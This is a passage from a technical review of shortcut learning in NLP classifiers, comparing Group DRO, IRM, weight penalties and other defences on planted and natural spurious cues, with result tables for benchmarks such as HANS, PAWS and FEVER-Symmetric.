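After 20 epochs, ERM and Group DRO are nearly equal. After three, Group DRO is 11.7 points better on the worst group, far more than the sampling error of about 1.5 points. Early stopping alone raised ERM's worst-group accuracy by only 0.3 points, so the gain came from combining early stopping with group labels. Three epochs is a standard length for fine-tuning BERT, so developers who follow standard practice already apply the regularisation that Group DRO needs.

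Weight decay did not work as a substitute. Sagawa and colleagues tried seven strengths on BERT, from 0.01 to 10, and worst-group accuracy was similar to or worse than without it. In image classification, strong weight decay helped Group DRO but hurt ERM. On bird photographs where the background is the shortcut, ERM's worst-group accuracy fell from 60.0% to 21.3% because the penalty kept the model from fitting many minority examples.

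Results on the same photographs show a limit of the zero-loss argument. With standard regularisation, Group DRO and ERM both fitted all the training data, but Group DRO reached 76.9% accuracy on the worst group and ERM reached 60.0%. Training with two objectives can lead to different solutions even when the objectives have the same optimal solutions.

Fixed group weights are a simpler alternative to Group DRO. Sagawa and colleagues prove that, for convex losses, some set of weights gives the same solution as Group DRO, but the proof does not cover neural networks. On MNLI, sampling all groups equally often gave a worst-group accuracy of 64.8%, below the 66.4% that ERM reached in the same comparison. Group DRO can also help when the group labels are inexact, at least for images. In a test on photographs of faces, where gender was the shortcut for hair colour, Sagawa and colleagues replaced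 the gender labels with labels for lipstick and four irrelevant attributes. Group DRO still reached 78.9% accuracy on the worst of the original groups, compared with 86.7% with the correct labels and 37.8% for ERM.

### Which weights a penalty removes

Ordinary weight penalties don't use environments or groups. *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?* (Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo, 2025) examines when such a penalty gives a shortcut a weight of zero. Its theory covers linear models trained on features that other networks have extracted.

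In a simple example, the target is $Y=C+U$, where $C$ and $U$ are uncorrelated relevant features with a variance of 1. In the training data, the shortcut is exactly a weighted sum of the two, $S=\delta_cC+\delta_uU$. Many sets of weights then fit perfectly, because the model can replace part of $C$ and $U$ with $S$, and a weak penalty determines which set it learns. If $\delta_c$ and $\delta_u$ are positive, one unit of weight on $S$ replaces $\delta_c+\delta_u$ units on the other two features. An L1 penalty, the sum of the absolute weights, so reliably excludes the shortcut only if $\delta_c+\delta_u$ is below 1. An L2 penalty, the sum of the squared weights, excludes it only if $S$ is uncorrelated with $Y$, which a shortcut normally is not.

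The next table uses $\delta_c=\delta_u=0.71$, which gives $S$ a variance of 1. The last column is the mean squared error on new data where $S$ is unrelated to $C$ and $U$. Always predicting the average would give an error of 2.

| Penalty | Weight on $C$ | Weight on $U$ | Weight on $S$ | Error on new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 0 | 0 | 1.41 | 4 |
| L2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 1 |
| L2, with $S$ penalised 1,000 times as much | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.001 | Nearly 0 |

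The last row corresponds to causal effect regularisation, which penalises a feature more if its estimated causal effect on the label is small. It works here because someone has specified that the effect of $S$ is almost zero. Hong and colleagues also set this effect by hand in their experiments, so their good results for the method show the value of knowing the shortcut, not of the penalty by itself.

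Two of the paper's more optimistic claims do not hold in general. One is that standardising all the variables makes $\delta_c+\delta_u=1$, which would satisfy the L1 condition. If $C$ and $U$ are uncorrelated, standardising instead makes $\delta_c^2+\delta_u^2=1$, so two positive values sum to more than 1, as in the table.

The other claim, that an L2 penalty never increases the weight on a shortcut, is false. Suppose $Y=U$, and $S$ has a correlation of 0.8 with $U$. Without a penalty, the weights are 1 on $U$ and 0 on $S$. Adding 0.2 times the sum of squared weights to the mean squared error changes them to 0.7 and 0.2. The proof shows that L2 shrinks certain combinations of weights, which does not imply that it shrinks each weight. The paper's simulations agree with the counterexample. When the correlation between the shortcut and an unidentified relevant feature was close to zero, L2 reduced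 the test error from 0.76 to 0.0001. At a correlation of 0.41, it raised the error from 0.24 to 1.48.

Hong and colleagues also tried the penalties on MNLI, with features from BERT models and a shortcut that reversed between training and testing. Penalty strengths above 0.01 reduced the weights on the shortcut features but also made the predictions worse. In a small neural network, penalties on the first layer failed to remove a shortcut that they had removed from a linear model.

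The analysis applies most directly to methods that train a linear classifier on frozen features, such as DFR. DFR avoids the problem by balancing the groups before it applies its L1 penalty. In full fine-tuning, a cue such as word overlap has no single weight for a penalty to shrink, and the features change during training, so the linear conditions give no guarantee even when they hold.

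## Experiments with planted shortcuts

The proofs don't show how much IRM helps with real text, and this is hard to measure on ordinary datasets because nobody knows every shortcut they contain. Researchers therefore plant a shortcut by adding a cue to existing texts. They make the cue agree with the label at different rates in two training environments, then reverse its relationship to the label in the test data. Since the rest of each text stays the same, they can attribute a drop in accuracy after the reversal to the model's reliance on the cue.

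Choe, Ham and Park (2020), in *An Empirical Study of Invariant Risk Minimization*, removed the final punctuation from each sentence in SST-2 and added either a full stop, to stand for a positive label, or an exclamation mark, to stand for a negative one. The mark agreed with the label 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% in the test data. Before adding the marks, they flipped 25% of the labels at random so that the punctuation predicted the label better than the words did. The model was a simple classifier that averages word embeddings.

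On the reversed test data, ERM scored 30.4% and IRM scored 61.4%. The same classifier trained without the marks scored 61.5%, so IRM removed almost all of the shortcut's effect. The scores look low because of the flipped labels. A classifier that gets 80% of the original labels right, about the limit for this kind of model on SST-2, matches only 65% of the noisy ones. On new data from the two training environments, IRM scored 57.7% and 62.1%, while ERM scored 71.2% and 81.8%.

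### Three ways a shortcut can arise

Grunenwald and colleagues tested whether the origin of a shortcut matters. They used three tasks: predicting whether readers found an Amazon book review helpful, sorting AG News articles into four topics, and classifying film descriptions from IMDB as thriller or romance. For each task, they created a shortcut in three ways:

- **Label-generated.** The label determines a token, such as "sun" or "moon", which the program inserts before common function words. "The plot of the book" becomes "moon the plot moon of moon the book". As in the review example, the token agrees with the label 70% of the time in one environment, 90% in the other and never in the test data. The program also flips 20% of the training labels before it inserts the tokens.
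- **Confounding.** A hidden variable influences both the label and the token. When it disagrees with the true label, it often replaces that label in the training data. The token reports the hidden variable with an error rate of 1% in one environment and 10% in the other. In the test data, the token always reports the wrong value, and scoring uses the true labels.
- **Selection bias.** Nothing is inserted. Grunenwald and colleagues instead choose which texts to keep, so that helpful reviews are mostly positive, romance descriptions mostly long, and each news topic mostly within one range of lengths. The pattern holds for 70% of the texts in one environment, 90% in the other and none in the test data.

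Selection bias gives the experimenter less control, because the test texts differ in more than the cue. For example, a helpful but negative review may be harder to classify for reasons unrelated to the shortcut.

In all nine settings, the frozen encoder is DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT that turns each text into 768 numbers. ERM and IRM train the same linear classifier on these numbers, and only their objectives differ. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over three random seeds.

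| Shortcut | Dataset | ERM, ID | IRM, ID | ERM, OOD | IRM, OOD | OOD gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label-generated | Amazon | 81.4 | 75.8 | 11.7 | 67.2 | 55.5 |
| Label-generated | AG News | 81.0 | 76.9 | 41.7 | 79.8 | 38.1 |
| Label-generated | IMDB | 81.2 | 79.0 | 14.7 | 72.8 | 58.1 |
| Confounding | Amazon | 86.9 | 83.3 | 50.1 | 63.8 | 13.7 |
| Confounding | AG News | 86.2 | 74.5 | 24.4 | 69.9 | 45.5 |
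| Confounding | IMDB | 74.0 | 71.8 | 62.2 | 69.1 | 6.9 |
| Selection bias | Amazon | 84.3 | 78.8 | 54.4 | 72.1 | 17.7 |
| Selection bias | AG News | 92.6 | 88.1 | 75.6 | 83.6 | 8.0 |
| Selection bias | IMDB | 79.4 | 71.6 | 20.9 | 70.1 | 49.2 |

IRM scored 6.9 to 58.1 points higher than ERM on the reversed data across all settings, but 2.2 to 11.7 points lower on ID data, where the shortcut still worked. ERM scored 11.7% on Amazon, far below the 50% expected from guessing, so the classifier mostly followed the token. With selection bias on AG News, ERM still scored 75.6%, probably because an article's words reveal its topic much better than its length does. Unlike Choe and colleagues, Grunenwald and colleagues report no model trained without the shortcut, so the table doesn't show how much the shortcut still affects IRM.

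They chose $\lambda=100$ based on its OOD accuracy, which a developer without data from the new source could not do. The choice mattered little for the label-generated token. On Amazon, with 20% of the training labels flipped, every $\lambda$ from 50 to 125 gave accuracy between 63.5% and 67.8%, compared with 11.2% for ERM.

The confounding results are less reliable. In the runs used to choose $\lambda$, ERM beat IRM under confounding on every dataset, at every noise level and for every $\lambda$, although the accompanying text states that IRM consistently won. On AG News, ERM scored between 78% and 88% in these runs, compared with 24.4% in the main results. ERM has no $\lambda$, so the two sets of runs must differ in some other way, but the paper doesn't explain how.

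### Varying the gap and the label noise

Grunenwald and colleagues tested how much the shortcut's reliability must differ between environments for IRM to help. They kept the average agreement between cue and label at 85% and varied the gap between the two environments. A 20-point gap, for example, meant 75% agreement in one and 95% in the other. With no gap, IRM only matched ERM, but even a small gap often improved its OOD accuracy, which tended to rise as the gap widened.

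Choe and colleagues had found the same pattern with coloured digits, where colour is the shortcut and shape the intended cue. In a second experiment, colour's reliability differed by 10 points between the environments. They also made label noise differ, by varying amounts, so that shape predicted the label better in one environment than in the other. IRM scored 70.4% on the test data when the noise differed by 5 points, but only about 50% when it differed by 10. With larger differences, the model came to rely on colour, and its score fell towards ERM's level. IRM thus favoured whichever cue varied less, even when that was the shortcut.

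Grunenwald and colleagues also varied the share of training labels that they flipped. Flipping labels weakens the relation between the text and the label but leaves the planted token as reliable as before, because the program inserts it afterwards. These are the OOD accuracies for the label-generated token, in percent, with $\lambda=100$:

| Labels flipped | Amazon, ERM | Amazon, IRM | AG News, ERM | AG News, IRM | IMDB, ERM | IMDB, IRM |
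|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 41.2 | 67.6 | 80.7 | 73.3 | 51.6 | 68.5 |
| 10% | 24.8 | 67.1 | 64.5 | 78.2 | 35.0 | 71.6 |
| 20% | 11.2 | 67.2 | 41.0 | 80.2 | 14.9 | 73.3 |
| 25% | 6.1 | 67.2 | 30.9 | 80.5 | 7.5 | 73.8 |

As the noise increased, IRM's accuracy held steady or rose slightly, while ERM's fell sharply. IRM's largest gains over ERM therefore depend partly on noise that the experimenters added. With clean labels on AG News, ERM was 7.4 points better than IRM, since the articles predict their topics so well that the token can hardly reduce the training loss. With a smaller penalty, $\lambda=75$, IRM only matched ERM.

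Label noise probably also explains much of the 49.2-point gain for selection bias on IMDB. ERM scored 20.9% in the main results, close to the 20.0% it scored in tuning runs with 20% of the labels flipped. In tuning runs with clean labels, ERM scored 54.2% and IRM scored 70.7%, a gain of 16.5 points. The main results for selection bias on Amazon and AG News, by contrast, are close to those from runs with clean labels.

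### Shortcuts already in the text

A planted word such as "moon" has no connection with the text around it, whereas many real shortcuts are spread over names, pronouns and turns of phrase. Gender is one such shortcut in Bias in Bios, a collection of about 400,000 short biographies labelled with profession and gender. A model can infer gender from the wording even though it is not a separate input.

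Grunenwald and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish a mostly male profession from a mostly female one, such as physician from nurse. They resampled the biographies so that the person had the profession's usual gender 99% of the time in one environment and 80% in the other. No one in the test data had the usual gender for their profession. The researchers again flipped 25% of the training labels and raised $\lambda$ to 1,000.

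Over ten pairs of professions, average OOD accuracy rose from 43.35% with ERM to 78.78% with IRM. It rose for every pair, but not equally:

| Professions | ERM | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| Physician and nurse | 35.0% | 83.6% |
| Attorney and paralegal | 8.4% | 47.1% |
| DJ and paralegal | 74.9% | 81.5% |
| Average of the five most similar pairs | 28.3% | 72.3% |
| Average of the five least similar pairs | 58.4% | 85.3% |

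Two professions are "similar" if DistilBERT produces similar average features for their biographies. Attorneys and paralegals are the closest pair, so the classifier has little besides gender to separate them. Even IRM scored below the 50% expected from guessing on this pair. A DJ's biography contains plenty of other clues to distinguish it from a paralegal's. The gain for DJ and paralegal is uncertain, because IRM's accuracy had a standard deviation of 14.1 points over three seeds. In a supplementary test with six professions and a single seed, ERM scored 70.6% on the reversed data, and only about a quarter of its predictions followed gender.

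The association between gender and profession is natural, but Grunenwald and colleagues had to construct the environments using a gender label for each biography. A developer with the same labels could instead balance the genders within each profession or use Group DRO, and the experiment doesn't show whether IRM would do better than either. Grunenwald and colleagues leave comparisons with Group DRO and JTT to future work.

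Resampling also controls only the cue that the experimenters chose. Adragna, Madras and colleagues (2020) used a similar design for toxicity in *Fairness and Robustness in Invariant Learning*. They resampled the Civil Comments data so that mentions of an identity matched the toxic label 80% of the time in one environment, 90% in the other and 10% in the test data. With a linear classifier on frozen sentence embeddings, IRM raised OOD accuracy from 48.2% to 58.1% when the identity was Black, from 48.6% to 57.0% for Muslim and from 55.7% to 60.5% for LGBTQ. It made little difference for a group of psychiatric and intellectual conditions (63.0% and 62.5%). They estimated that a classifier unaffected by the shortcut could reach 80%.

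To find out what IRM had learned, Adragna and colleagues replaced the sentence embeddings with word embeddings, which they either summed over each comment, preserving information about its length, or averaged, removing that information. They also gave the classifier an explicit marker for the identity. IRM scored 62.3% on the reversed data with summed embeddings but 50%, no better than guessing, with averaged ones. ERM fell to 12% with averaged embeddings.

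Adragna and colleagues conclude that IRM had relied on comment length, which predicted toxicity about equally well in all their environments without causing it. The test is not conclusive, because averaging also makes the numbers much smaller, and a classifier with weight decay may have trouble using them. But a shortcut could well be stable across all the environments in this design. Comment length might predict toxicity much less well on a site that limits comment length.

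### Actor names in film reviews

An actor's name is a harder shortcut to remove than "moon", because the model already has associations with the name from pretraining. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) created the ActorCorr dataset by replacing names in IMDB reviews shortened to two sentences. They put one actor's name in positive training reviews and another's in negative ones. They measure reliance on the names as the drop in accuracy when the original name in a review is replaced with that of the actor associated with the opposite label.

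Eshuijs and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, on reviews of which only 0.3% contained planted names, and measured a 33-point loss in accuracy. Accuracy on negative reviews fell from 69.9% to 33.4% when the reviews named the actor associated with praise. When 1% of the training reviews contained the names, the model misclassified every review with a misleading actor.

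Grunenwald and colleagues planted an actor's name in 5% of the training reviews, using Morgan Freeman for positive reviews and Adam Sandler for negative ones. The name always matched the label in one environment and matched it 85% of the time in the other. Their test set contains three versions of each review, one with no planted name, one with the name that matches its label and one with the name that contradicts it. Their OOD accuracy pools all three versions.

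| | ERM | IRM, $\lambda=10$ | IRM, $\lambda=50$ | IRM, $\lambda=75$ | IRM, $\lambda=100$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled OOD accuracy | 0.739 | 0.745 | 0.732 | 0.726 | 0.704 |
| Accuracy lost to the misleading name, average | 0.186 | 0.146 | 0.082 | 0.061 | 0.049 |
| In negative reviews | 0.221 | 0.179 | 0.134 | 0.124 | 0.148 |
| In positive reviews | 0.151 | 0.114 | 0.031 | −0.001 | −0.051 |

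With $\lambda=10$, IRM raised pooled accuracy only from 0.739 to 0.745, a difference smaller than the variation between seeds. With $\lambda=100$, IRM lowered pooled accuracy to 0.704 while cutting the average loss from 0.186 to 0.049.

The pooled figure understates the benefit because it includes ERM's correct predictions on reviews where the name reveals the label. On reviews with a misleading name, accuracy rose from 0.574 with ERM to 0.671 with $\lambda=100$. On reviews with a helpful name, it fell from 0.870 to 0.726, as it should when a shortcut is removed. The drawback is that accuracy also fell on reviews without a planted name, from 0.759 to 0.716.

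The average drop in accuracy, however, overstates the benefit. With $\lambda=100$, adding Morgan Freeman to negative reviews still lowered accuracy by 14.8 points, while adding Adam Sandler to positive reviews raised it by 5.1 points. The classifier had started to associate Sandler's name with positive sentiment, and the two effects partly cancelled in the average. Grunenwald and colleagues suggest that the names may have had unequal associations in DistilBERT from the start, so that one penalty strength cannot suit both.

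ERM's loss of 18.6 points is also much smaller than GPT-2's 33 points, although the names were more than ten times as common in ERM's training data. Fine-tuning may be part of the reason, though the models also differ. Eshuijs and colleagues copied internal activations between runs with and without the planted name, and found that a few attention heads in the last layers attend to the name and shift the prediction. Together with the first layer's processing of the name, these heads reproduced 57% of the accuracy loss in positive reviews. Training only a linear classifier cannot create such heads, so results with a frozen encoder may understate how strongly a fine-tuned model relies on a rare cue.

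### Fine-tuned BERT and natural cues

In *IRM—when it works and when it doesn't*, Dranker, He and Belinkov (2021) fine-tuned the whole model on natural language inference, moving in three steps from artificial to natural data.

The first experiment used a toy problem in which each sentence was a single letter, with an extra letter added as the shortcut. When the shortcut was reversed at test time, ERM's accuracy fell to 0%, while IRM reached 100%.

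For the second step, they fine-tuned BERT on SNLI, an inference dataset similar to MNLI, and put a marker for one of the three labels in front of each hypothesis. The marker was right 70% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other. When the marker was always wrong, ERM scored 79.2% and IRM 83.5%. A model trained without markers scored 88.9%, so IRM recovered less than half of the accuracy that ERM lost.

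ERM did much better here than in most of the experiments by Grunenwald and colleagues, even though the marker was as reliable as their tokens. Dranker and colleagues added no label noise in this step, and BERT can get about 90% of the original labels right from the text, compared with 80% from the marker. This matches the AG News results with clean labels, where ERM also relied mainly on the text and IRM had little to correct.

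The third step used two shortcuts already in the datasets: words in the hypothesis that give away the label, and word overlap between premise and hypothesis. Dranker and colleagues trained a helper model on only the shortcut. They counted the shortcut as helpful in an example if the helper was confident and right, and as misleading if it was confident and wrong. They then sampled two environments, one where the shortcut was helpful in 70% of the examples that contained it and one where it was helpful in 90%. The scores are accuracy on SNLI for the hypothesis words and macro F1, which gives the two classes equal weight, on MNLI for word overlap.

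| Cue | Test examples | ERM | IRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis words | Cue misleading | 62.6 | 65.1 |
| Hypothesis words | No cue | 84.5 | 82.6 |
| Hypothesis words | Cue helpful | 97.4 | 91.4 |
| Word overlap | Cue misleading | 62.7 | 64.1 |
| Word overlap | No cue | 85.2 | 83.8 |
| Word overlap | Cue helpful | 96.7 | 95.4 |

Where the cue was misleading, IRM gained only 2.5 and 1.5 points, and it lost nearly as much where there was no cue. For word overlap, IRM's score on the misleading examples had a standard deviation of 3.9 points over five seeds, so the gain could easily be due to chance. Shortcuts don't fully explain the low scores of both methods. Two of the five annotators disagreed with the majority on 31% of the misleading SNLI examples, compared with 11% of the helpful ones, which suggests that the misleading examples are harder for people too.

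The small gain for overlap combines a rise in accuracy from 49.0% to 59.7% on entailed pairs that share few words with a fall from 80.7% to 77.8% on non-entailed pairs that share many. HANS tests for errors on pairs of the latter kind, and IRM did worse than ERM on HANS for all three types of shortcut. Neither method reached 6% accuracy on the non-entailed HANS examples.

Dranker and colleagues then varied three properties of the training data: how many examples contain the cue, how strongly it predicts the label, and how many examples there are. IRM tended to beat ERM when all three were high. It lost its advantage when the cue was rare, which may partly explain why it helped so little with names in 5% of film reviews and so much with tokens planted throughout the texts. When the cue was word overlap, IRM beat ERM only with the largest training set. Some runs on smaller sets collapsed to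 near-chance accuracy. Accuracy on the training data collapsed too, so a developer could detect this failure without OOD data.

Dranker and colleagues always used environments that differed in the strength of a known cue, and even with that help, IRM brought only small gains on natural shortcuts. They did not test natural text genres as environments, although Grunenwald and colleagues cite the study as evidence that IRM helps little in that setting. Genres or websites might do worse as environments, since nobody has chosen them to differ in the strength of a known cue.

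## Results on challenge sets and minority groups

IRM gained at most 2.5 points on the natural shortcuts that Dranker and colleagues tested. Methods that use group labels or a helper model have gained far more on challenge sets. Korakakis and colleagues compared ten shortcut defences with ERM by fine-tuning BERT with each method under five random seeds. The table gives average accuracy in percent for ERM and the six methods explained earlier.

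| Method | QQP (ID) | PAWS | MNLI (ID) | HANS | FEVER (ID) | FEVER-Symmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 90.2 | 33.8 | 84.9 | 62.4 | 88.4 | 55.9 |
| Product of experts | 89.1 | 51.3 | 83.8 | 69.7 | 86.5 | 61.9 |
| JTT | 89.3 | 52.5 | 84.1 | 71.8 | 87.1 | 62.3 |
| Confidence regularisation | 89.8 | 52.7 | 84.7 | 71.9 | 87.1 | 62.4 |
| Group DRO | 89.5 | 52.9 | 84.3 | 72.5 | 87.5 | 64.1 |
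| DFR | 89.4 | 53.5 | 84.4 | 72.3 | 87.2 | 62.7 |
| InterpoLL | 89.8 | 56.9 | 84.6 | 75.6 | 87.8 | 68.7 |

All six methods beat empirical risk minimisation (ERM) on all three challenge sets, and none lost more than 1.9 points on in-distribution data. The other four methods gained about as much on the challenge sets but lost up to 3.7 points on in-distribution data.

### PAWS and the constant answer

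The gains on PAWS are the largest, but every PAWS score in the table is lower than a program would get by always answering "different". InterpoLL, the best method in the table, reached 56.9%. Zhang and colleagues report that 31.3% of the Quora pairs in PAWS are paraphrases, so the constant answer is right on about 69% of them. In the 677 pairs that researchers normally use for testing, roughly a quarter seem to be paraphrases, which would put the constant answer above 70%. This estimate combines results from two papers. An ordinary BERT model in *Mind the Trade-off* got 96.9% of the paraphrases right but only 9.8% of the other pairs, and *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples* (2019) gives BERT's overall accuracy on the 677 pairs as 32.2%.

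Korakakis and colleagues don't state which part of PAWS they used. In the part built from Wikipedia sentences, 44.2% of the pairs are paraphrases, so a constant answer would score only 56%. But their ERM score suggests they used the Quora part. In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) trained BERT on QQP and measured 36.1% on the Quora pairs and 46.9% on the Wikipedia pairs.

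A method can score below the constant answer and still have achieved something, because overall accuracy combines two very different numbers. The next table shows them separately, using results from *Mind the Trade-off* and, for one more method, *CausalAPM* (2023). Learned-mixin is a variant of the product of experts in which the main model learns how much to rely on the helper for each example.

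| Model | Paraphrases | Other pairs | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT with ERM | 96.9 | 9.8 | 53.4 |
| Confidence regularisation | 91.0 | 19.8 | 55.4 |
| CausalAPM | 79.1 | 31.3 | 55.2 |
| Product of experts | 71.0 | 49.9 | 60.5 |
| Learned-mixin | 69.7 | 51.7 | 60.7 |
| Always "different" | 0 | 100 | 50 |

The product of experts gained 40 points on non-paraphrases and lost 26 on paraphrases. Much of this change comes from the model answering "different" more often. If a random 27% of BERT's "same" answers were changed to "different", accuracy on paraphrases would fall to 71.0%, matching the product of experts, and accuracy on non-paraphrases would rise to 33.9%. The product of experts reached 49.9% on non-paraphrases, so about 24 of the 40 points require no better understanding of the questions. The remaining 16 suggest some ability to tell the two kinds of pair apart. By the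 same calculation, confidence regularisation's 10-point gain includes 5.5 points that require no better understanding and 4.5 that suggest this ability.

A model that always gives the same answer would score 0% on worst-group accuracy. On PAWS, worst-group accuracy would be 9.8% for ERM, 19.8% for confidence regularisation and 49.9% for the product of experts, compared with 50% for random guessing.

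Zhang and colleagues also report the area under the precision-recall curve, which depends only on whether paraphrases get higher scores than other pairs, not on how readily a model answers "different". A random ranking would get about 31%, roughly the share of paraphrases in the data. BERT trained on QQP got 35.1%, little better than chance, and adding PAWS pairs to its training data raised this to 83.1%. Korakakis and colleagues report only overall accuracy, so it is unclear how much of InterpoLL's 23-point gain comes from better ranking.

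A model that is worse at paraphrase identification can still score higher on PAWS. Tu and colleagues trained a BERT model from random weights, and it scored lower than the pretrained model on QQP (83.0% against 90.8%) but higher on PAWS (40.6% against 36.1%).

The shift towards "different" also affects QQP's own questions. In *Mind the Trade-off*, the product of experts lowered accuracy on duplicates from 88.4% to 80.8% and raised accuracy on non-duplicates from 92.5% to 93.5%. Confidence regularisation lowered accuracy on duplicates by 3.4 points. A model that gives less weight to word overlap will miss some true duplicates. This is hard to avoid on QQP, because the helper, which was given only word-overlap features, classified almost 80% of the training pairs correctly. It was correct with a confidence above 0.8 on 53% of the training pairs, compared with 12% in MNLI, so confidence regularisation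 softens the targets for most of QQP.

Published PAWS scores for the same method also differ between papers. For confidence regularisation, the class accuracies in *Mind the Trade-off* imply an overall score of about 42%, Li and colleagues list 43.0% from earlier work in their paper on DBR, and Korakakis and colleagues report 52.7%. In the comparison by Korakakis and colleagues, the nine methods other than InterpoLL all score between 51.3% and 53.8%, whereas the scores that Li and colleagues collected for earlier methods range from 43.0% to 57.4%. A difference of a point or two on PAWS is therefore weak evidence for ranking one method above another.

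DBR raised accuracy on PAWS from 33.5% to 41.8% and lowered it by only 0.3 points on QQP. The small gain on PAWS makes sense because DBR masks only three words per example, and the overlap between two questions is spread across more words than that.

### HANS and FEVER-Symmetric

HANS is easier to interpret because its labels are balanced. A model that answers "not entailed" more often scores higher overall only if most of the additional "not entailed" answers are correct. The gains of 7 to 13 points in the table therefore reflect better separation of entailed and non-entailed examples.

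The improvement is uneven across the three kinds of overlap in HANS. In *Mind the Trade-off*, confidence regularisation raised accuracy from 52.7% to 66.5% where the hypothesis is a continuous stretch of the premise, as with the premise "The doctor near the actor danced" and the hypothesis "The actor danced". Where the hypothesis is a complete clause of the premise, accuracy rose from 57.9% to 67.2%. For general word overlap, which includes sentences with the nouns swapped, it rose only from 72.4% to 73.3%.

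Accuracy on HANS also improves with changes to training that don't target the shortcut. Confidence regularisation without its softened targets, where the model just copies its teacher, still raised accuracy from 61.1% to 64.4%, compared with 69.1% for the full method. Korakakis and colleagues found that plain mixup scored 69.3%, almost the same as the product of experts. A good score on HANS is therefore weak evidence that a method works for the reason its inventors give.

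DBR raised the HANS score from 62.4% to 68.6% with no loss on MNLI. Li and colleagues write that it beats every other method on HANS, but they list one at 68.7%. They also don't report the variation between seeds, and in *Mind the Trade-off* that variation was 1.1 to 2.6 points on HANS.

The gains shrink on tests that don't focus on one shortcut. Korakakis and colleagues also used the MNLI stress test, which covers a wider range of weaknesses. ERM scored 62.9% on it, compared with 63.1% for Group DRO, 62.8% for JTT and 61.9% for the product of experts, although these three methods had gained 7 to 10 points on HANS. InterpoLL did better, at 66.5%. Gains were also modest on MNLI-hard, the part of MNLI's test data that a model reading only the hypothesis gets wrong. *Mind the Trade-off* reports 76.8% there for BERT, 78.3% for confidence regularisation and 79.8% for the product of experts, with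 both methods using a helper model that read only hypotheses. DBR raised accuracy from 77.0% to 78.8%. These gains of 1.5 to 3 points on human-written examples are close to what IRM achieved on natural cues.

FEVER-Symmetric has balanced labels as well, so 50% is the score to beat. Here too the size of the gain depends on the study:

| Method | Gain in *Mind the Trade-off*, version 1 | Gain in *Mind the Trade-off*, version 2 | Gain in Korakakis and colleagues |
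|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence regularisation | 2.6 | 1.8 | 6.5 |
| Product of experts | 3.8 | 1.1 | 6.0 |

With fewer than 1,000 test pairs, the sampling error is at least about 1.6 points, so the smaller gains could be due to chance. Version 2 is also easier for an ordinary model, since BERT scored 64.4% on it and 57.9% on version 1. *Mind the Trade-off* also tested a simpler method, proposed earlier by Schuster and colleagues, that gives less weight to claims whose phrases predict the label. It raised accuracy on version 1 to 61.7%, the same as the product of experts, but lost only 0.3 points on FEVER, while the product of experts lost 2.5.

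DBR gained 4.1 points on version 1 and 3.3 on version 2. Masking the suspected words in every example, instead of mainly in those estimated to be most likely to contain a shortcut, eliminated the gain on version 1.

### A few hundred counterexamples

A training method can give more weight to minority examples only if the dataset contains some. Tu and colleagues counted 727 examples in MNLI where every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise but the premise doesn't entail it. McCoy and colleagues, who counted differently, found 261. In QQP, Tu and colleagues found 247 pairs that use the same words but differ in meaning.

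Tu and colleagues tested whether BERT learns from non-entailed examples with high word overlap by deleting such examples from MNLI, starting with those that had the highest overlap. After they removed 6.4% of the training data, most pretrained models scored near chance on HANS, no better than models without pretraining. Deleting the same number of random examples did not have this effect. Pretraining had helped the models learn from rare counterexamples, but they still relied on overlap when the data contained none.

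They then tested the same idea on paraphrases by training one BERT model on several tasks at once. Adding HANS, MNLI and a similar inference dataset to QQP raised accuracy on PAWS from 36.1% to 45.9% and slightly improved accuracy on QQP. The next table shows the effect of deleting particular examples from this mixture.

| Deleted from training | Accuracy on PAWS |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 45.9 |
| 228 QQP pairs with identical words and different meanings | 38.2 |
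| 228 random QQP pairs | 44.3 |
| 727 high-overlap, non-entailed MNLI examples | 44.3 |
| 727 random MNLI examples | 45.0 |
| All of HANS | 45.3 |

Most of the gain depended on 228 pairs, or 0.06% of QQP. Removing all of HANS made little difference, so the added tasks had made the model better at learning from the few counterexamples in QQP itself rather than taught it about word order directly. Deleting 228 random pairs should change almost nothing, so the 1.6-point drop in that row indicates how much these scores vary by chance.

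On HANS, the same approach raised BERT's accuracy from 62.5% to 68.2%. Most of the gain came from examples with general word overlap, where accuracy rose from 75.8% to 89.5%. Accuracy on the other two kinds of overlap rose by 2.8 and 0.4 points. This matches the training data, where 85% of the 727 counterexamples are of the general kind.

Models need more counterexamples to learn PAWS than to learn HANS. When Tu and colleagues trained models directly on each set, all the models quickly reached 100% on HANS, whose sentences come from a handful of templates. On PAWS, they struggled to reach 90% even with 11,990 training pairs. PAWS sentences average 20.7 words, compared with 9.2 in HANS, and have more complex syntax.

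The scarcity of counterexamples probably explains the class accuracies on PAWS. QQP has only 247 pairs that show why word order matters, so reweighting mostly makes a model rely less on word overlap. Extra examples help more. An experiment in *Mind the Trade-off* added 2,500 PAWS pairs to QQP and tested on the remaining 10,000 or so. ERM scored 71.6% and confidence regularisation 77.1%, both better than always giving the same answer. In earlier experiments by Zhang and colleagues, ERM reached 85.0% with nearly five times as many PAWS pairs, although on a different test set.

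Minority examples also take longer to learn. When Tu and colleagues fine-tuned BERT for up to 20 epochs, accuracy on MNLI levelled off after about three, but accuracy on HANS kept rising until around the tenth. Their models averaged 62.5% on HANS, compared with 53.8% in the original experiments by McCoy and colleagues. Longer training does not help with every shortcut. Sagawa and colleagues found that ERM's worst-group accuracy on MNLI's negation groups was about 66% after both three and 20 epochs.

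Korakakis and colleagues also tried the opposite, removing the MNLI examples that support the shortcuts, namely entailments with high overlap and contradictions with a negation. ERM's accuracy fell to 58.9% on MNLI and from 62.4% to 54.3% on HANS. In the remaining data, high overlap suggests that the premise does not entail the hypothesis, so the model may have learned the reverse shortcut. InterpoLL, trained on the same data, scored 65.3% on MNLI and 71.9% on HANS.

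### Minority groups in toxicity and product reviews

Korakakis and colleagues also tested minority groups in CivilComments, Amazon reviews and FDCL18, a collection of tweets labelled for abuse.

| Method | FDCL18, average | FDCL18, minority | CivilComments, average | CivilComments, minority | Amazon, 10th-percentile reviewer |
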